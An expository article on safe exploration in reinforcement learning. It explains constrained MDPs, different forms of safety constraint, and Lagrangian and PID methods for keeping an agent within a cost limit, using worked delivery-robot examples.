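# Safe exploration in reinforcement learning: changing safety constraints and the use of demonstrations

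## Why learning by trial and error needs safety constraints

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by acting. It tries an action, receives a number that scores the result, and gradually shifts toward the actions that scored well. It has to try actions whose results it cannot yet predict, and some of these do harm. The announcement of OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a set of simulated training tasks, gives the example of a factory robot arm learning to assemble parts. At the start of training, the arm may flail at random and could hit anyone working nearby. Safe exploration is the problem of keeping such harm within bounds while the agent learns.

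*A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) defines safe reinforcement learning as maximizing expected reward in problems where it matters to perform reasonably or to respect safety constraints "during the learning and/or deployment processes". Later work often repeats this definition. The "and/or" is important because a method can do a great deal of damage during learning and still end with a safe policy. The survey sorts the methods of the time into two families. One changes the quantity that the agent optimizes, for instance by guarding against the worst case. The other leaves that quantity alone and changes how the agent explores, using outside knowledge or a measure of risk.

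*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) listed safe exploration as a research problem. It noted that engineers could often avoid the problem by hand-coding a safe response. For example, a robot helicopter can override its learned policy and climb whenever it gets too close to the ground. This works when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them in advance, but an agent that runs a power grid has far too many ways to fail. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, later proposed that the field standardize on constraints as the mathematical form for safety requirements. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, report that this is now the prevalent form.

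### States, policies and value

At each step, the agent observes a state *s*, a description of its current situation, and chooses an action *a*. The environment returns a reward r(s, a) and moves to a new state with a probability that depends only on the current state and action. This setup is called a Markov decision process (MDP).

A policy π is the rule by which the agent chooses. It assigns to each state a probability for every available action, so a policy may be partly random. The value function measures how good a policy is from a given state onward:

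V^π(s) = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + … ], starting from s₀ = s

Here E is the average over random outcomes, and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Averaging the value over the possible starting states gives a single score for the policy, J_R(π). Ordinary reinforcement learning searches for the policy with the highest J_R(π).

Exploration means taking actions that do not look best on current information but may teach the agent something. A common rule, epsilon-greedy, picks a random action with a small probability ε and the best-looking action otherwise, without accounting for danger. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* points out that more elaborate exploration can be worse, since an agent that consistently carries out a bad plan may do more harm than one that makes isolated random moves. A demonstration, which is a recorded sequence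 of states and actions from a person, a controller or another agent, provides information without that risk to the agent.

### The constrained problem

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds a second number to each step, the cost c(s, a), which records how unsafe the step was. The expected total cost of a policy, J_C(π), has the same form as J_R(π), with cost in place of reward. A person chooses a cost limit *d*, and the problem becomes:

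maximize J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

A CMDP can have several costs, each with its own limit. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) describes this as an MDP with several reward functions, where one sets the objective and the others restrict what policies can do. These limits apply to averages over many runs. Stricter constraints apply to every step or to the probability of a bad outcome.

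Take a delivery robot that chooses between two routes on each trip. The short route earns a reward of 10 and causes 0.2 collisions per trip on average. The long route earns 6 and causes 0.01. The operator sets the cost limit at 0.05 collisions per trip. Always taking the short route breaks the limit fourfold, and always taking the long route meets it with room to spare. The robot can use that room by taking the short route on a fraction *p* of trips, chosen at random:

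0.2p + 0.01(1 − p) = 0.05, so p = 0.04 / 0.19 ≈ 0.21

The best policy therefore takes the short route about 21% of the time and earns 6 + 4p ≈ 6.84 per trip. No policy that always makes the same choice does as well within the limit. Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020) stress in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* that the best policy for a CMDP may have to be random, and that the usual step-by-step method of solving an MDP can fail for this reason.

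A designer might prefer to keep ordinary reinforcement learning and subtract a fixed penalty from the reward whenever a collision occurs. The table shows the resulting score per trip for three penalty sizes.

| Policy | Reward | Expected collisions | Score at penalty 10 | Score at penalty 21.05 | Score at penalty 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always short | 10 | 0.20 | 8.00 | 5.79 | 4.00 |
| Short on 21% of trips | 6.84 | 0.05 | 6.34 | 5.79 | 5.34 |
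| Always long | 6 | 0.01 | 5.90 | 5.79 | 5.70 |

The short route scores higher when the penalty is below 4 / 0.19 ≈ 21.05, and the long route scores higher when it is above. At exactly 21.05, all mixtures of the two routes score the same, including always taking the short route, so maximizing the score gives no reason to settle on taking the short route 21% of the time. Setting the penalty too high is tolerable in this example, because the robot stays safe and gives up 0.84 of reward per trip. Setting it slightly too low is much worse. A penalty of 20 is close to 22, but it leads to collisions at four times the limit.

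Ray and colleagues raise two objections to fixed penalties. The first is that a designer cannot tell which penalty will give the desired level of safety before running the learning algorithm. In the robot's case, the figure of 21.05 depends on the rewards and collision rates of both routes, which the robot was supposed to discover. The second is that even a penalty that eventually leads to a safe policy does nothing to keep the agent safe during training. OpenAI describes the constrained alternative with a self-driving car that pays a fine for each collision. The designer picks an acceptable collision rate, and the algorithm raises the fine until the car meets it. Tuning the penalty also cannot solve every such problem. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) showed that no reward function that stays fixed over time can express a class of problems that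 includes constrained MDPs.

Even when cost is separate from reward, a designer can specify either one incorrectly. If the designer forgets to assign a cost to some kind of harm, the constraint will not prevent it. Critics have also objected that constraints only move the problem of specifying what people want from one function to another. Ray and colleagues answer that techniques for learning a reward function from human data can also be used to learn a cost function. They also conjecture, without testing it, that constraints carry over between tasks better than rewards do. For example, a reward for assembling one product is of little use for assembling another, but a cost for striking a person applies to both tasks.

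### Safe results and safe learning

The 21% policy is safe by the operator's standard, but the robot does not know it at the start. If it learns about the short route by driving it 50 times, it causes about 50 × 0.2 = 10 collisions, while the limit allows 2.5. Even after those 50 trips, its estimate of the collision rate has a standard error of about 0.06, assuming at most one collision per trip, which is larger than the limit itself. Efroni and colleagues note more generally that an agent in an unknown CMDP cannot evaluate its constraints exactly and has to rely on estimates.

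The robot could instead spread out its 50 short trips. If it already knew the collision rates, it could follow the 21% policy on every trip, which would meet the limit each time and take about 240 trips in total. The short trips would still cause 10 collisions, but at a slower rate. If it knew only that the long route is safe and that the short route causes at most one collision per trip, it could take the short route on only 4% of trips, and completing the 50 short trips would take more than 1,200 trips in total.

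We need several measures to distinguish these cases. Suppose training consists of K episodes, each a single run of the task, such as one delivery, and the agent uses policy π_k in episode k.

- The violation of the final policy is max(0, J_C(π_K) − d), the amount by which the last policy exceeds the limit.
- A training-time violation is an episode in which J_C(π_k) is greater than d. Experimenters seldom know J_C exactly, so many count unsafe events or report the cost rate, which is the average cost over the whole of training.
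- The sum with cancellation adds up J_C(π_k) − d over all episodes, so that very safe episodes offset unsafe ones.
- The sum without cancellation adds up max(0, J_C(π_k) − d), so that a safe episode counts as zero.

Under these definitions, a collision is not the same as a violation. A robot that follows the 21% policy satisfies the constraint even though it collides about once in 20 trips, while a robot that always takes the short route violates the constraint even on a trip without a collision. Ray and colleagues recommend reporting the cost rate along with the final policy's reward and constraint satisfaction. They insist that any measure of safety during training cover all of the agent's actual experience, because an agent that behaves well in separate test runs may have caused many accidents between them.

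The two sums can lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose the robot alternates between a policy that takes the short route on 42% of trips, with an expected cost of 0.09, and one that never takes it, with an expected cost of 0.01. Against a limit of 0.05, the errors are +0.04 and −0.04. Over 100 episodes, the sum with cancellation is 0, and the sum without it is 50 × 0.04 = 2. The average reward is also 6.84, the same as that of the best constrained policy. A measure that allows cancellation therefore gives this robot the same score as a perfect one, although its expected cost exceeds the limit in every second episode.

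Many real algorithms behave this way: they adjust a penalty up and down during training, and the policy then tends to swing back and forth around the best one, as *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (Müller, Alatur and colleagues, 2024) explains. The standard guarantees for these algorithms cover only a policy drawn at random from all those used in training. Efroni and colleagues, who drew attention to such "error cancellations", could bound the total violation without cancellation only for a slower kind of algorithm that solves a planning problem in every episode. *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Müller, Ramponi and colleagues, 2023) later proved such a bound for one penalty-adjusting method, and the 2024 paper extended the result to a more efficient one, for problems with finitely many states and actions. These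 bounds are sublinear, meaning that the total violation grows more slowly than the number of episodes, so the average shrinks toward zero, but they still allow serious violations early on.

How far cautious trips can make up for riskier ones depends on the harm. The alternating robot causes about 5 collisions in 100 trips, the same as the 21% policy, so an operator who cares only about the yearly repair bill can ignore the difference. But it matters to the people on the street during the riskier trips, who bear almost twice the risk that the operator agreed to. As Müller and colleagues point out, if a car hits a wall in one episode, driving too cautiously in the next does not undo the crash.

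### Why some prior knowledge is unavoidable

A limit on average cost lets an agent make some mistakes, but even one mistake is too many if the agent can't recover from it. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difficulty with a problem called "Heaven or Hell". An agent has two actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and it can't tell which is which until it has tried one.

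No learning rule can be sure of both finding the better action and avoiding catastrophe. Suppose action 1 is good and action 2 leads to Hell in one environment, and the reverse holds in another. Before its first choice the agent has seen the same things in both, so any learning rule must pick action 1 with the same probability *q* in both. The agent therefore ends in Hell with probability 1 − *q* in the first environment and *q* in the second, and one of these is at least one half. Adding a third, harmless action with a middling reward does not help, because an agent that always takes it never finds the better action, and an agent that ever tries another faces the original risk. García and Fernández had made the same point in practical terms, noting that an agent that explores at random has to visit a harmful state before it can label the state as harmful.

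Most of the mathematical theory of reinforcement learning assumes that the agent can recover from every error. Some work resets the agent periodically, and some assumes that every state remains reachable from every other. Other work avoids the problem less obviously, by judging the agent only on how it acts from the state it has reached. By that standard, an agent trapped where none of its actions make any difference is performing perfectly, even if its own error put it there.

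Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, studied agents that are certain to approach the best possible behavior in any environment a computer could simulate. Such an agent must keep trying everything, because an untried action might always lead to something better. They proved that, unless the environment offers near-maximal reward forever, every conceivable event, including the agent's own destruction, will either happen or become permanently unreachable for the agent. They call an agent "incapacitated" in the second case, though they admit that the word suits a chess program poorly. The theorem applies only to agents that meet this demanding standard. An agent with a less demanding goal can stop exploring, and the same paper describes one that leaves exploration to a mentor and is guaranteed, in the long run, to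 do at least as well as the mentor.

Safe learning therefore needs information that does not come from the agent's own trials. The delivery robot could use a model, such as a map with pedestrian counts, to predict collisions before driving anywhere. A simulator serves the same purpose, though *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* argues that some real-world exploration will probably always be necessary, because simulators cannot capture complex situations perfectly. The agent can also use knowledge of a region where mistakes are harmless. For example, a quadcopter high above the ground can try almost anything because there is time to rescue it.

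Another source is the smoothness assumption that similar situations have similar consequences. It lets a robot that has driven one quiet street draw conclusions about the next. The assumption does not help in a case like Heaven or Hell, where the agent has no similar experience, and it is most useful in combination with a teacher. Plaut and colleagues combine the two in an agent that acts by itself in familiar states and asks a mentor what to do in unfamiliar ones. They prove that its total shortfall against the mentor and its total number of questions both grow more slowly than the number of time steps, even when some errors are irreversible. The guarantee weakens quickly as the description of a state gets longer. With *n* numbers per state, the bound on the total shortfall grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) over T steps. With ten numbers, the bound on the average shortfall per step therefore falls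 by only about half over a million steps, ignoring constants.

A teacher also has to pay attention. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) examines two accidents with self-driving vehicles and attributes them mainly to people's failure to engage with the safety feature rather than to its technical function.

Demonstrations require less from the teacher, who can record them in advance. The robot could start from the logged trips of human couriers and so avoid much of the random driving at the beginning. García and Fernández describe using such records either to give the agent a starting point for further exploration or to derive a complete policy offline before it acts. Both uses depend on the teacher's skill and on which situations the records include. Once the agent explores beyond those situations, it can reach states for which it has no example, and García and Fernández conclude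 that a good starting point cannot by itself prevent accidents from then on.

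## The forms a safety constraint can take

A limit on expected cost does not distinguish frequent minor harm from rare severe harm. The delivery robot's best policy meets its limit of 0.05 by colliding on about 5% of trips, at a cost of 1 per collision. Suppose another policy never collides but scrapes a railing once on every trip, and the operator has set the cost of a scrape at 0.05. Both policies have an expected cost of 0.05 per trip, so both satisfy the limit. An operator who would rather have the scrapes than the collisions needs a different form of constraint.

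Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compare seven common forms and work out how they relate. In the formulas below, C is the total undiscounted cost of one episode, c(s₀, a₀) + c(s₁, a₁) + …, so J_C(π) is the average of C.

### Limits on cost and probability

In a CMDP, the designer supplies a cost and a limit on its expected total, E[C] ≤ d. Wachi and colleagues say this form is popular because costs add up the way rewards do, so an algorithm can combine the two into one number and apply ordinary reinforcement learning. The constraint permits any pattern of harm with a low enough average, including rare disasters.

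A limit at every step requires

c(s_t, a_t) ≤ ξ for every step t, with probability one

where ξ is a threshold. Kushwaha and colleagues give the examples of a robot arm's torque, a car's distance from other vehicles and a drone's altitude. Exceeding a torque limit even once can damage the arm beyond repair. This form caps the worst moment but not the total. With ξ = 0.05 the scraping policy passes, and so would a policy that scraped the railing a thousand times per trip. The threshold can also vary over time, as a speed limit does along a road. A weaker version limits only the average cost of each step, E[c(s_t, a_t)] ≤ ξ_t. It cannot separate the two policies if their costs fall at the same point of the trip.

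A joint chance constraint limits the probability of ever entering an unsafe state:

P[s_t is in S_unsafe for some t] ≤ ξ

Here the designer labels a set of unsafe states, S_unsafe, without grading how bad each one is. The choice of labels can change which policy looks safer. If only collisions count as unsafe, the scraping policy has a 0% probability of entering an unsafe state and the colliding policy has 5%. If any contact counts, the scraping policy rises to 100% while the colliding policy stays at 5%. Wachi and colleagues note that this form is hard to solve directly, so most methods approximate it or assume something about the environment, such as known linear dynamics. Assuming known dynamics means that somebody has to supply a model as well as the labels.

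A limit that must hold with probability one is written P[C ≤ d] = 1. *Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) motivates this form with the landing of a plane, where a success probability of 0.99 may not be enough. A designer can relax it to P[C > d] ≤ ε, which *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) calls a value-at-risk constraint. At ε = 5% the colliding policy passes. It would still pass if each collision cost 1,000, because the constraint limits only how often C exceeds d.

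Conditional value at risk (CVaR) takes their size into account. It is the average cost of the worst fraction α of episodes, and the constraint is

CVaR_α(C) = min over η of ( η + E[max(0, C − η)] / α ) ≤ d

At α = 10%, half of the colliding policy's worst trips include a collision and the other half have zero cost, so its CVaR is 0.5. At α = 5%, its CVaR is 1. The scraping policy has a CVaR of 0.05 at both levels. Any policy that satisfies the CVaR limit also satisfies the value-at-risk limit with ε = α, but the colliding policy shows that the reverse does not hold. Notation differs between papers. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) uses 1 − α for the worst fraction, so the 10% above corresponds to α = 0.9 in that paper.

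| Constraint | Scraping policy | Colliding policy |
|---|---|---|
| Expected total cost at most 0.05 | 0.05, passes | 0.05, passes |
| Cost at most 0.05 at every step | 0.05, passes | up to 1, fails |
| Probability of a collision at most 1% | 0%, passes | 5%, fails |
| Probability of any contact at most 5% | 100%, fails | 5%, passes |
| Total cost at most 0.05 in almost every episode | always, passes | 95% of trips, fails |
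| Probability of a total above 0.05 at most 5% | 0%, passes | 5%, passes |
| Average of the worst 10% of episodes at most 0.05 | 0.05, passes | 0.5, fails |

Limits on rare outcomes need more data than limits on averages. In a batch of 100 trips, the worst 1% is a single trip. Tangri and Calliess show that estimates of the tail become unstable as ε shrinks, and they rely instead on the mean μ and variance σ² of the total cost, which every episode helps to estimate. Cantelli's inequality then bounds the probability of a large cost:

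P[C − μ ≥ λ] ≤ σ² / (σ² + λ²)

The colliding policy has a variance of 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475, so the bound on its probability of having a cost of 0.5 or more is 0.0475 / (0.0475 + 0.45²) = 19%. The true probability is 5%. The bound is conservative, so it rules out some policies that would have met the limit.

Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, compared policies' average safety with their safety in the worst episodes. They ran the final policies of five standard algorithms for 100 episodes each, with a limit of 25 unsafe steps per episode. On PointGoal1, a simulated task in which a robot has to reach goals among hazards, constrained policy optimization (CPO) averaged 19 unsafe steps per episode, within the limit, but its worst 10% of episodes averaged 139. The other four algorithms exceeded the limit on average.

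Tetteh and Fleming then tried four families of stricter constraints on the same task, including limits on CVaR. As they tightened the constraints, the reward fell to nearly zero while the CVaR stayed above about 130. But in simulated running tasks with a speed threshold, even limits on expected cost brought the cost of the worst episodes within 25 without ruining the reward, provided that training used a lower limit. They suggest this is because safe episodes with a high reward were common in the running tasks and rare in the navigation tasks. Some tasks may therefore have no useful policy that meets a stricter constraint.

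### Rules in logic and in ordinary language

Some requirements concern the order of events, which a cost that depends only on the current state and action cannot capture. An operator may want the robot to visit a charger whenever its battery runs low, or to wait for a green light before crossing. Linear temporal logic (LTL) expresses such rules with operators for "always" (G), "eventually" (F) and "until" (U). The rule "never collide" becomes G(not collision), and the charging rule becomes G(low battery → F at charger). The scraping policy satisfies the "never collide" rule, but the colliding policy breaks it.

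To apply an LTL rule, a program translates it into an automaton, a machine whose state records which parts of the rule have yet to be satisfied. After the battery runs low, for instance, the automaton stays in a "must visit charger" state until the robot reaches the charger. Adding this state to the agent's own state gives the agent the memory the rule requires. The designer supplies the formula and a way to decide from sensor readings whether "collision" or "at charger" is true at a given moment.

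In *Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) use automata to detect violations of rules written in linear temporal logic (LTL). They convert each violation into a penalty and train the agent using a Lagrange multiplier, which is an adjustable weight on the penalty. This consistently reduced violations while keeping performance competitive in the driving simulator CARLA and a second environment called Zones. Because violations are only penalized, training discourages them but doesn't forbid them, even when a rule contains the word "always".

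Signal temporal logic applies to real-valued measurements such as distances, and it allows a robustness score, which measures the margin by which a run satisfies or violates a rule. If the rule is to stay at least 1 meter from people, a closest approach of 1.3 meters scores 0.3 and one of 0.8 meters scores −0.2. Earlier researchers used such scores as rewards in tasks of fixed length, according to *Accelerated Learning with Linear Temporal Logic using Differentiable Simulation* (2025). *Shielded Reinforcement Learning Under Dynamic Temporal Logic Constraints* (2026) presents a method that enforces the rules throughout training, not only in the final policy. Its rules cover periodic visits to a charger and targets that move along unknown paths, though the evidence so far comes from simulations. Shields built from logical rules work on the same principle, checking each action before the agent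 takes it.

Few operators can write temporal logic, and ordinary language asks less of them. *Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents* (2025) treats a written rule as the input to a mapping M, whose output is a cost function:

M("Do not reveal private data") = c(s, a)

These agents produce text, so a state is the text so far and an action is the next piece of text. The constraint is then an ordinary limit on expected total cost. If that limit is above zero, the rule "do not reveal private data" permits some disclosures as long as they are rare enough on average, though most people would read it as "never".

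The mapping is also hard to check. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Free-form Natural Language Constraints and Pre-Trained Language Models* (2024) uses pre-trained language models to interpret the rule and predict the cost, so users can phrase rules freely, whereas earlier systems could handle only fixed or structured phrasings. The paper also notes that without a true cost function, it is difficult to determine whether the agent has broken a rule. If the same model is used to train the agent and to evaluate it, the test will not reveal a misreading of the rule.

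### Converting one form into another

An unsafe set becomes a cost when the designer assigns 1 to each step in an unsafe state and 0 to every other step. The expected total cost is then the expected number of unsafe steps. The probability of entering an unsafe state at all cannot be larger than this number, so a limit on the number also limits the probability:

P[s_t is in S_unsafe for some t] ≤ E[number of steps in S_unsafe]

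The two sides can differ widely. If a robot enters a forbidden square on 5% of trips and stays for ten steps each time, the left side is 0.05 and the right side is 0.5. The designer can make them equal by counting the cost at most once per episode. For limits that apply at every step, Kushwaha and colleagues describe a related method in which any violation sends the agent into a heavily penalized failure state that it cannot leave.

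Several forms of constraint become equivalent when the limit is zero. Costs are never negative, so their average can be zero only if, with probability 1, every step of an episode has zero cost. With a 0-or-1 cost, E[C] ≤ 0 therefore means that the agent never enters an unsafe state. Trials alone cannot confirm that a policy meets this standard, since a policy that collides on 3% of trips still has about a 5% chance of completing 100 trips without a collision.

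For a limit above zero, Sootla and colleagues convert the total into a limit at every step by adding the remaining budget *z* to the state. Without discounting, the budget changes as follows:

z₀ = d and z_{t+1} = z_t − c(s_t, a_t)

The total cost stays within *d* exactly when *z* never falls below zero, or equivalently when c(s_t, a_t) ≤ z_t at each step. Because the policy receives *z* as part of the state, it can take a narrow gap while it has budget left and a detour when the budget is low. During training, Sauté RL replaces the reward with a large penalty whenever *z* is negative. Any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can then solve the problem, and in principle one policy can serve several budgets.

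Sootla and colleagues proved that if the penalty is infinite and some policy avoids it, the best policy for the converted problem is also the best policy that stays within budget in almost every episode. They also proved that the optimal values for finite penalties approach the infinite case as the penalty grows. In their experiments on a double pendulum, raising the penalty from 0 to 100 reduced the number of episodes over budget, but penalties of 10,000 and 100,000 produced new ones, probably for numerical reasons. Removing *z* from the state made the policy too cautious on the same task. Without information about the remaining budget, the policy left part of it unused.

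The double pendulum also shows how a limit on the average can fail. CPO and a Lagrangian method both met the limit there, but by favoring the task from some starting positions and safety from others. Sauté RL performed best overall. On tasks from Safety Gym, it stayed within budget in all but a few episodes, while the other two methods regularly exceeded it. Tetteh and Fleming had less success adding the remaining budget to the state on PointGoal1, where this was one of their four families that failed to control the worst episodes. The two studies used different versions of the benchmark and different budgets. Sauté RL is designed to produce a safe final policy, and Sootla and colleagues list violations during training as an unsolved problem.

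### Enforcing a limit at every step with an emergency stop

*Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2023) addresses violations during training. Its generalized safe exploration problem requires the cost c(s_t, a_t) to stay at or below a threshold b_t at every step of every training episode. The agent learns b_t only when it reaches step *t*. A fixed threshold is a special case, as is a total budget, where b_t is the amount remaining. The problem does not cover limits on expected cost or on CVaR.

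Their method, MASE, works in four steps:

1. For each action, the agent estimates the cost and a margin of error, and adds the two.
2. It chooses only among actions whose sum is within the current threshold.
3. After acting, it checks whether any action in the new state passes this test. If none does, it triggers an emergency stop, which ends the episode and returns it to the starting state.
4. It penalizes the action that led to the dead end, so that later policies avoid it.

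With a threshold of 0.3, for example, an action with an estimated cost of 0.2 and a margin of 0.05 passes, but one with an estimated cost of 0.15 and a margin of 0.2 does not. The penalty in the last step is a constant divided by the smallest margin among the actions in the dead-end state. Early in training, the margins are wide and many stops are unnecessary, so the penalty is mild. It grows as the margins narrow, and MASE also revises the penalties it has already stored.

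If all the margins are valid with probability at least 1 − δ, MASE respects the limit throughout training with at least that probability. The guarantee also requires an emergency stop that works from every state. A delivery robot on a sidewalk may have one, but an airplane in flight does not. Stopping can also be expensive if a person has to fetch the robot each time. The paper leaves teaching the robot to return on its own for future work.

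In tests on PointGoal1 and a similar task with a simulated car, MASE stayed within a limit of 20 in every episode. CPO and a Lagrangian method repeatedly exceeded the limit, especially early in training, and Sauté RL did so in some episodes. The tradeoff was that MASE had a lower final reward than its competitors. MASE could still take up to 20 unsafe steps per episode, since each one counted as 1 toward the limit. Because no action can add more than 1, every action passes the test until the agent has taken 20 unsafe steps.

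Guarantees of safety during training are much more common for limits at every step than for limits on expected total cost. In the survey's table of representative methods, nine of the ten that enforce a per-step limit with probability one have this guarantee. Only one of the methods that learn by acting under a limit on expected total cost has it. An agent can check a per-step limit one action at a time, whereas an expected total depends on everything the policy will do afterward. Many of the guarantees depend on strong assumptions, such as known dynamics or a cost that varies smoothly between similar situations.

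### When the cost misses the harm

All these forms depend on costs, labels or wording that somebody supplies. The comparison between scraping and colliding, for example, depended on the operator's judgment that 20 scrapes are as bad as one collision. If some scrapes graze pedestrians but the bumper sensor records them as railing contact, the scraping policy injures people and still passes six of the seven tests in the table.

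Details of the cost can have the same effect. In Tetteh and Fleming's running tasks, each step above the speed threshold adds 1 to the cost, however far above it the agent is. With a limit of 25, an episode with 25 steps at twice the permitted speed satisfies the constraint, but one with 26 steps at 1% over the permitted speed violates it. Discounting can also make late harm count for very little. With a discount factor of 0.99, a collision at step 500 adds only 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.007 to the discounted cost, so a policy that always collides then satisfies a discounted limit of 0.05. The 2026 robot navigation paper avoids this by limiting the undiscounted total. It also uses a layered cost that begins to rise before a collision, which warns the agent while it can still keep its distance.

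A cost may also be right in some conditions and wrong in others. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, defines safety in driving by the clearance

distance to the nearest vehicle − (d₀ + h × speed)

where d₀ is a minimum gap and *h* is a time allowance. With a gap of 2 meters and an allowance of one second, a car needs 7 meters at 5 meters per second and 32 meters at 30 meters per second. A fixed requirement of 7 meters would therefore rate some dangerous driving at high speed as safe. Tomashevskiy warns more generally that constraints fixed at design time may become unsafe or too cautious as conditions change.

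An algorithm can also infer the cost from human judgments. In *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (2024), an evaluator labels whole segments of behavior as safe or unsafe, and a segment counts as unsafe if it contains even one unsafe state. The algorithm can therefore assign a cost to harmless states that often appear alongside unsafe ones. With accurate labels and enough data, this error makes the policy look more dangerous than it is, which is safer than the reverse. If the evaluator overlooks a kind of harm, however, the algorithm can underestimate the danger.

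Even with a correct cost, a policy can appear to meet a limit that it breaks, because the agent has to estimate the future cost of its actions and may underestimate it. Gao, Ding and colleagues (2026) identify this as a key cause of violations during training in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*. Their method stores the unsafe states the agent has visited and adds an extra cost near them. In their experiments, this significantly reduced violations, with reward comparable to that of the other methods.

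## Optimizing a policy under a cost limit

If the delivery robot had the exact reward and collision rate of each route, it could calculate the best mixture of routes directly. Kushwaha and colleagues describe a linear program that does this for any CMDP with a known model and a moderate number of states. A learning agent has only estimates, and they change as its policy changes. Most algorithms therefore alternate between improving the policy slightly and correcting it slightly for safety.

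### Adjusting the price of a collision

The Lagrangian method combines reward and cost into one objective:

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ (J_C(π) − d)

The Lagrange multiplier λ is a price per unit of cost, and it changes during training. Each iteration has three steps:

1. The algorithm keeps λ fixed and improves the policy's score, J_R − λJ_C.
2. The agent runs the new policy and estimates its expected cost J_C.
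3. The algorithm updates the price: λ ← max(0, λ + η (J_C − d)).

The step size η sets how strongly the price reacts. The maximum keeps λ from becoming negative, which would reward collisions.

Each price λ has a maximum value of L over all policies. For the robot, this maximum is the larger of 10 − 0.15λ (always short) and 6 + 0.04λ (always long). It falls to 6.84 at λ = 21.05 and then rises. This lowest value equals the reward of the best mixture. The equality is called strong duality, and it is why we search for the right price. The update in step 3 moves λ toward the point where the maximum is lowest.

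The table shows the robot's choices, starting from λ = 0 with η = 50. The robot knows both routes exactly and takes the one with the higher score.

| Iteration | λ | Score of short route | Score of long route | Choice | Change in λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10.00 | 6.00 | short | +7.5 |
| 2 | 7.5 | 8.50 | 5.93 | short | +7.5 |
| 3 | 15 | 7.00 | 5.85 | short | +7.5 |
| 4 | 22.5 | 5.50 | 5.78 | long | −2 |
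| 5 | 20.5 | 5.90 | 5.80 | short | +7.5 |
| 6 | 28 | 4.40 | 5.72 | long | −2 |
| 7 | 26 | 4.80 | 5.74 | long | −2 |
| 8 | 24 | 5.20 | 5.76 | long | −2 |
| 9 | 22 | 5.60 | 5.78 | long | −2 |
| 10 | 20 | 6.00 | 5.80 | short | +7.5 |

The first three policies exceed the limit. From iteration 5, the Lagrange multiplier repeats its values every 19 iterations, and the robot takes the short route in 4 of them. Over a full cycle, the average cost is exactly 0.05 and the average reward is 6.84. The method has converged in the sense that choosing a policy at random from the cycle does as well on average as the best constrained policy. But the 4 short-route policies in each cycle have four times the permitted collision rate, however long training continues. An operator who stopped training after iteration 100, for example, would deploy one of them.

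The multiplier λ cannot reflect this problem because it adds up signed errors, so iterations below the limit offset violations. As long as λ stays above zero, λ/η equals this signed sum. After 100 iterations, λ is 28, so the signed sum is 28/50 = 0.56. Without this offsetting, the violations sum to 3.6, and that total grows by 0.6 in every cycle.

The step size η mainly affects the start of training. With η = 5, the first 29 policies exceed the limit. With η = 200, the penalty weight passes 21.05 after a single violation, but in the long run the robot still takes the short route 4 times in 19. No rule for setting the penalty weight can avoid this as long as the robot always picks the single best route.

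### Why the price oscillates

In practice, the policy is usually a neural network that changes gradually. The algorithm adjusts the network's weights to raise J_R − λJ_C, often dividing by 1 + λ so that a large λ doesn't cause a huge step. These gradual changes let the robot reach mixtures of the two routes, but they can also produce a smoother kind of oscillation.

Suppose the share *p* of short trips rises at the rate 4 − 0.19λ, which is the net benefit of taking the short route more often. Suppose λ rises at the rate η(0.19p − 0.04). If p″ is the acceleration of *p*, and we ignore that *p* must stay between 0 and 1, then

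p″ = −0.0361 η (p − 0.21)

This equation also describes a weight on a frictionless spring. When *p* falls past 0.21, the price is at its peak, so *p* keeps falling. The price then drops too far, and *p* rises again.

In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) found the same pattern in Safety Gym. With a simulated four-legged robot and a cost limit of 200, the multiplier lagged a quarter of a cycle behind the cost throughout training. They saw oscillation or overshoot in most of the environments they tried. Proofs that the method converges typically require the multiplier to change more slowly than the policy, which allows many unsafe policies before the penalty takes full effect.

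Their remedy comes from control engineering, where the ordinary multiplier update is an integral controller, one that responds to the accumulated error. They added two terms to make a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller:

λ = max(0, K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D ∂)

Here Δ = J_C − d is the current violation, and *I* is the running sum of Δ, kept at zero or above. ∂ is the latest increase in cost, or zero if the cost fell. The constants K_P, K_I and K_D set the strength of each term. Setting K_P and K_D to zero recovers the ordinary method.

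The proportional term raises λ as soon as a violation occurs and lowers it as soon as the violation shrinks. In the robot's equation, it adds −0.0361 K_P p′, where p′ is the rate of change of *p*. This acts as friction, so the swings die out. The derivative term responds to a rising cost before the cost reaches the limit. The integral term is still needed because, without it, λ would fall to zero once the cost reached the limit, and the cost would rise again.

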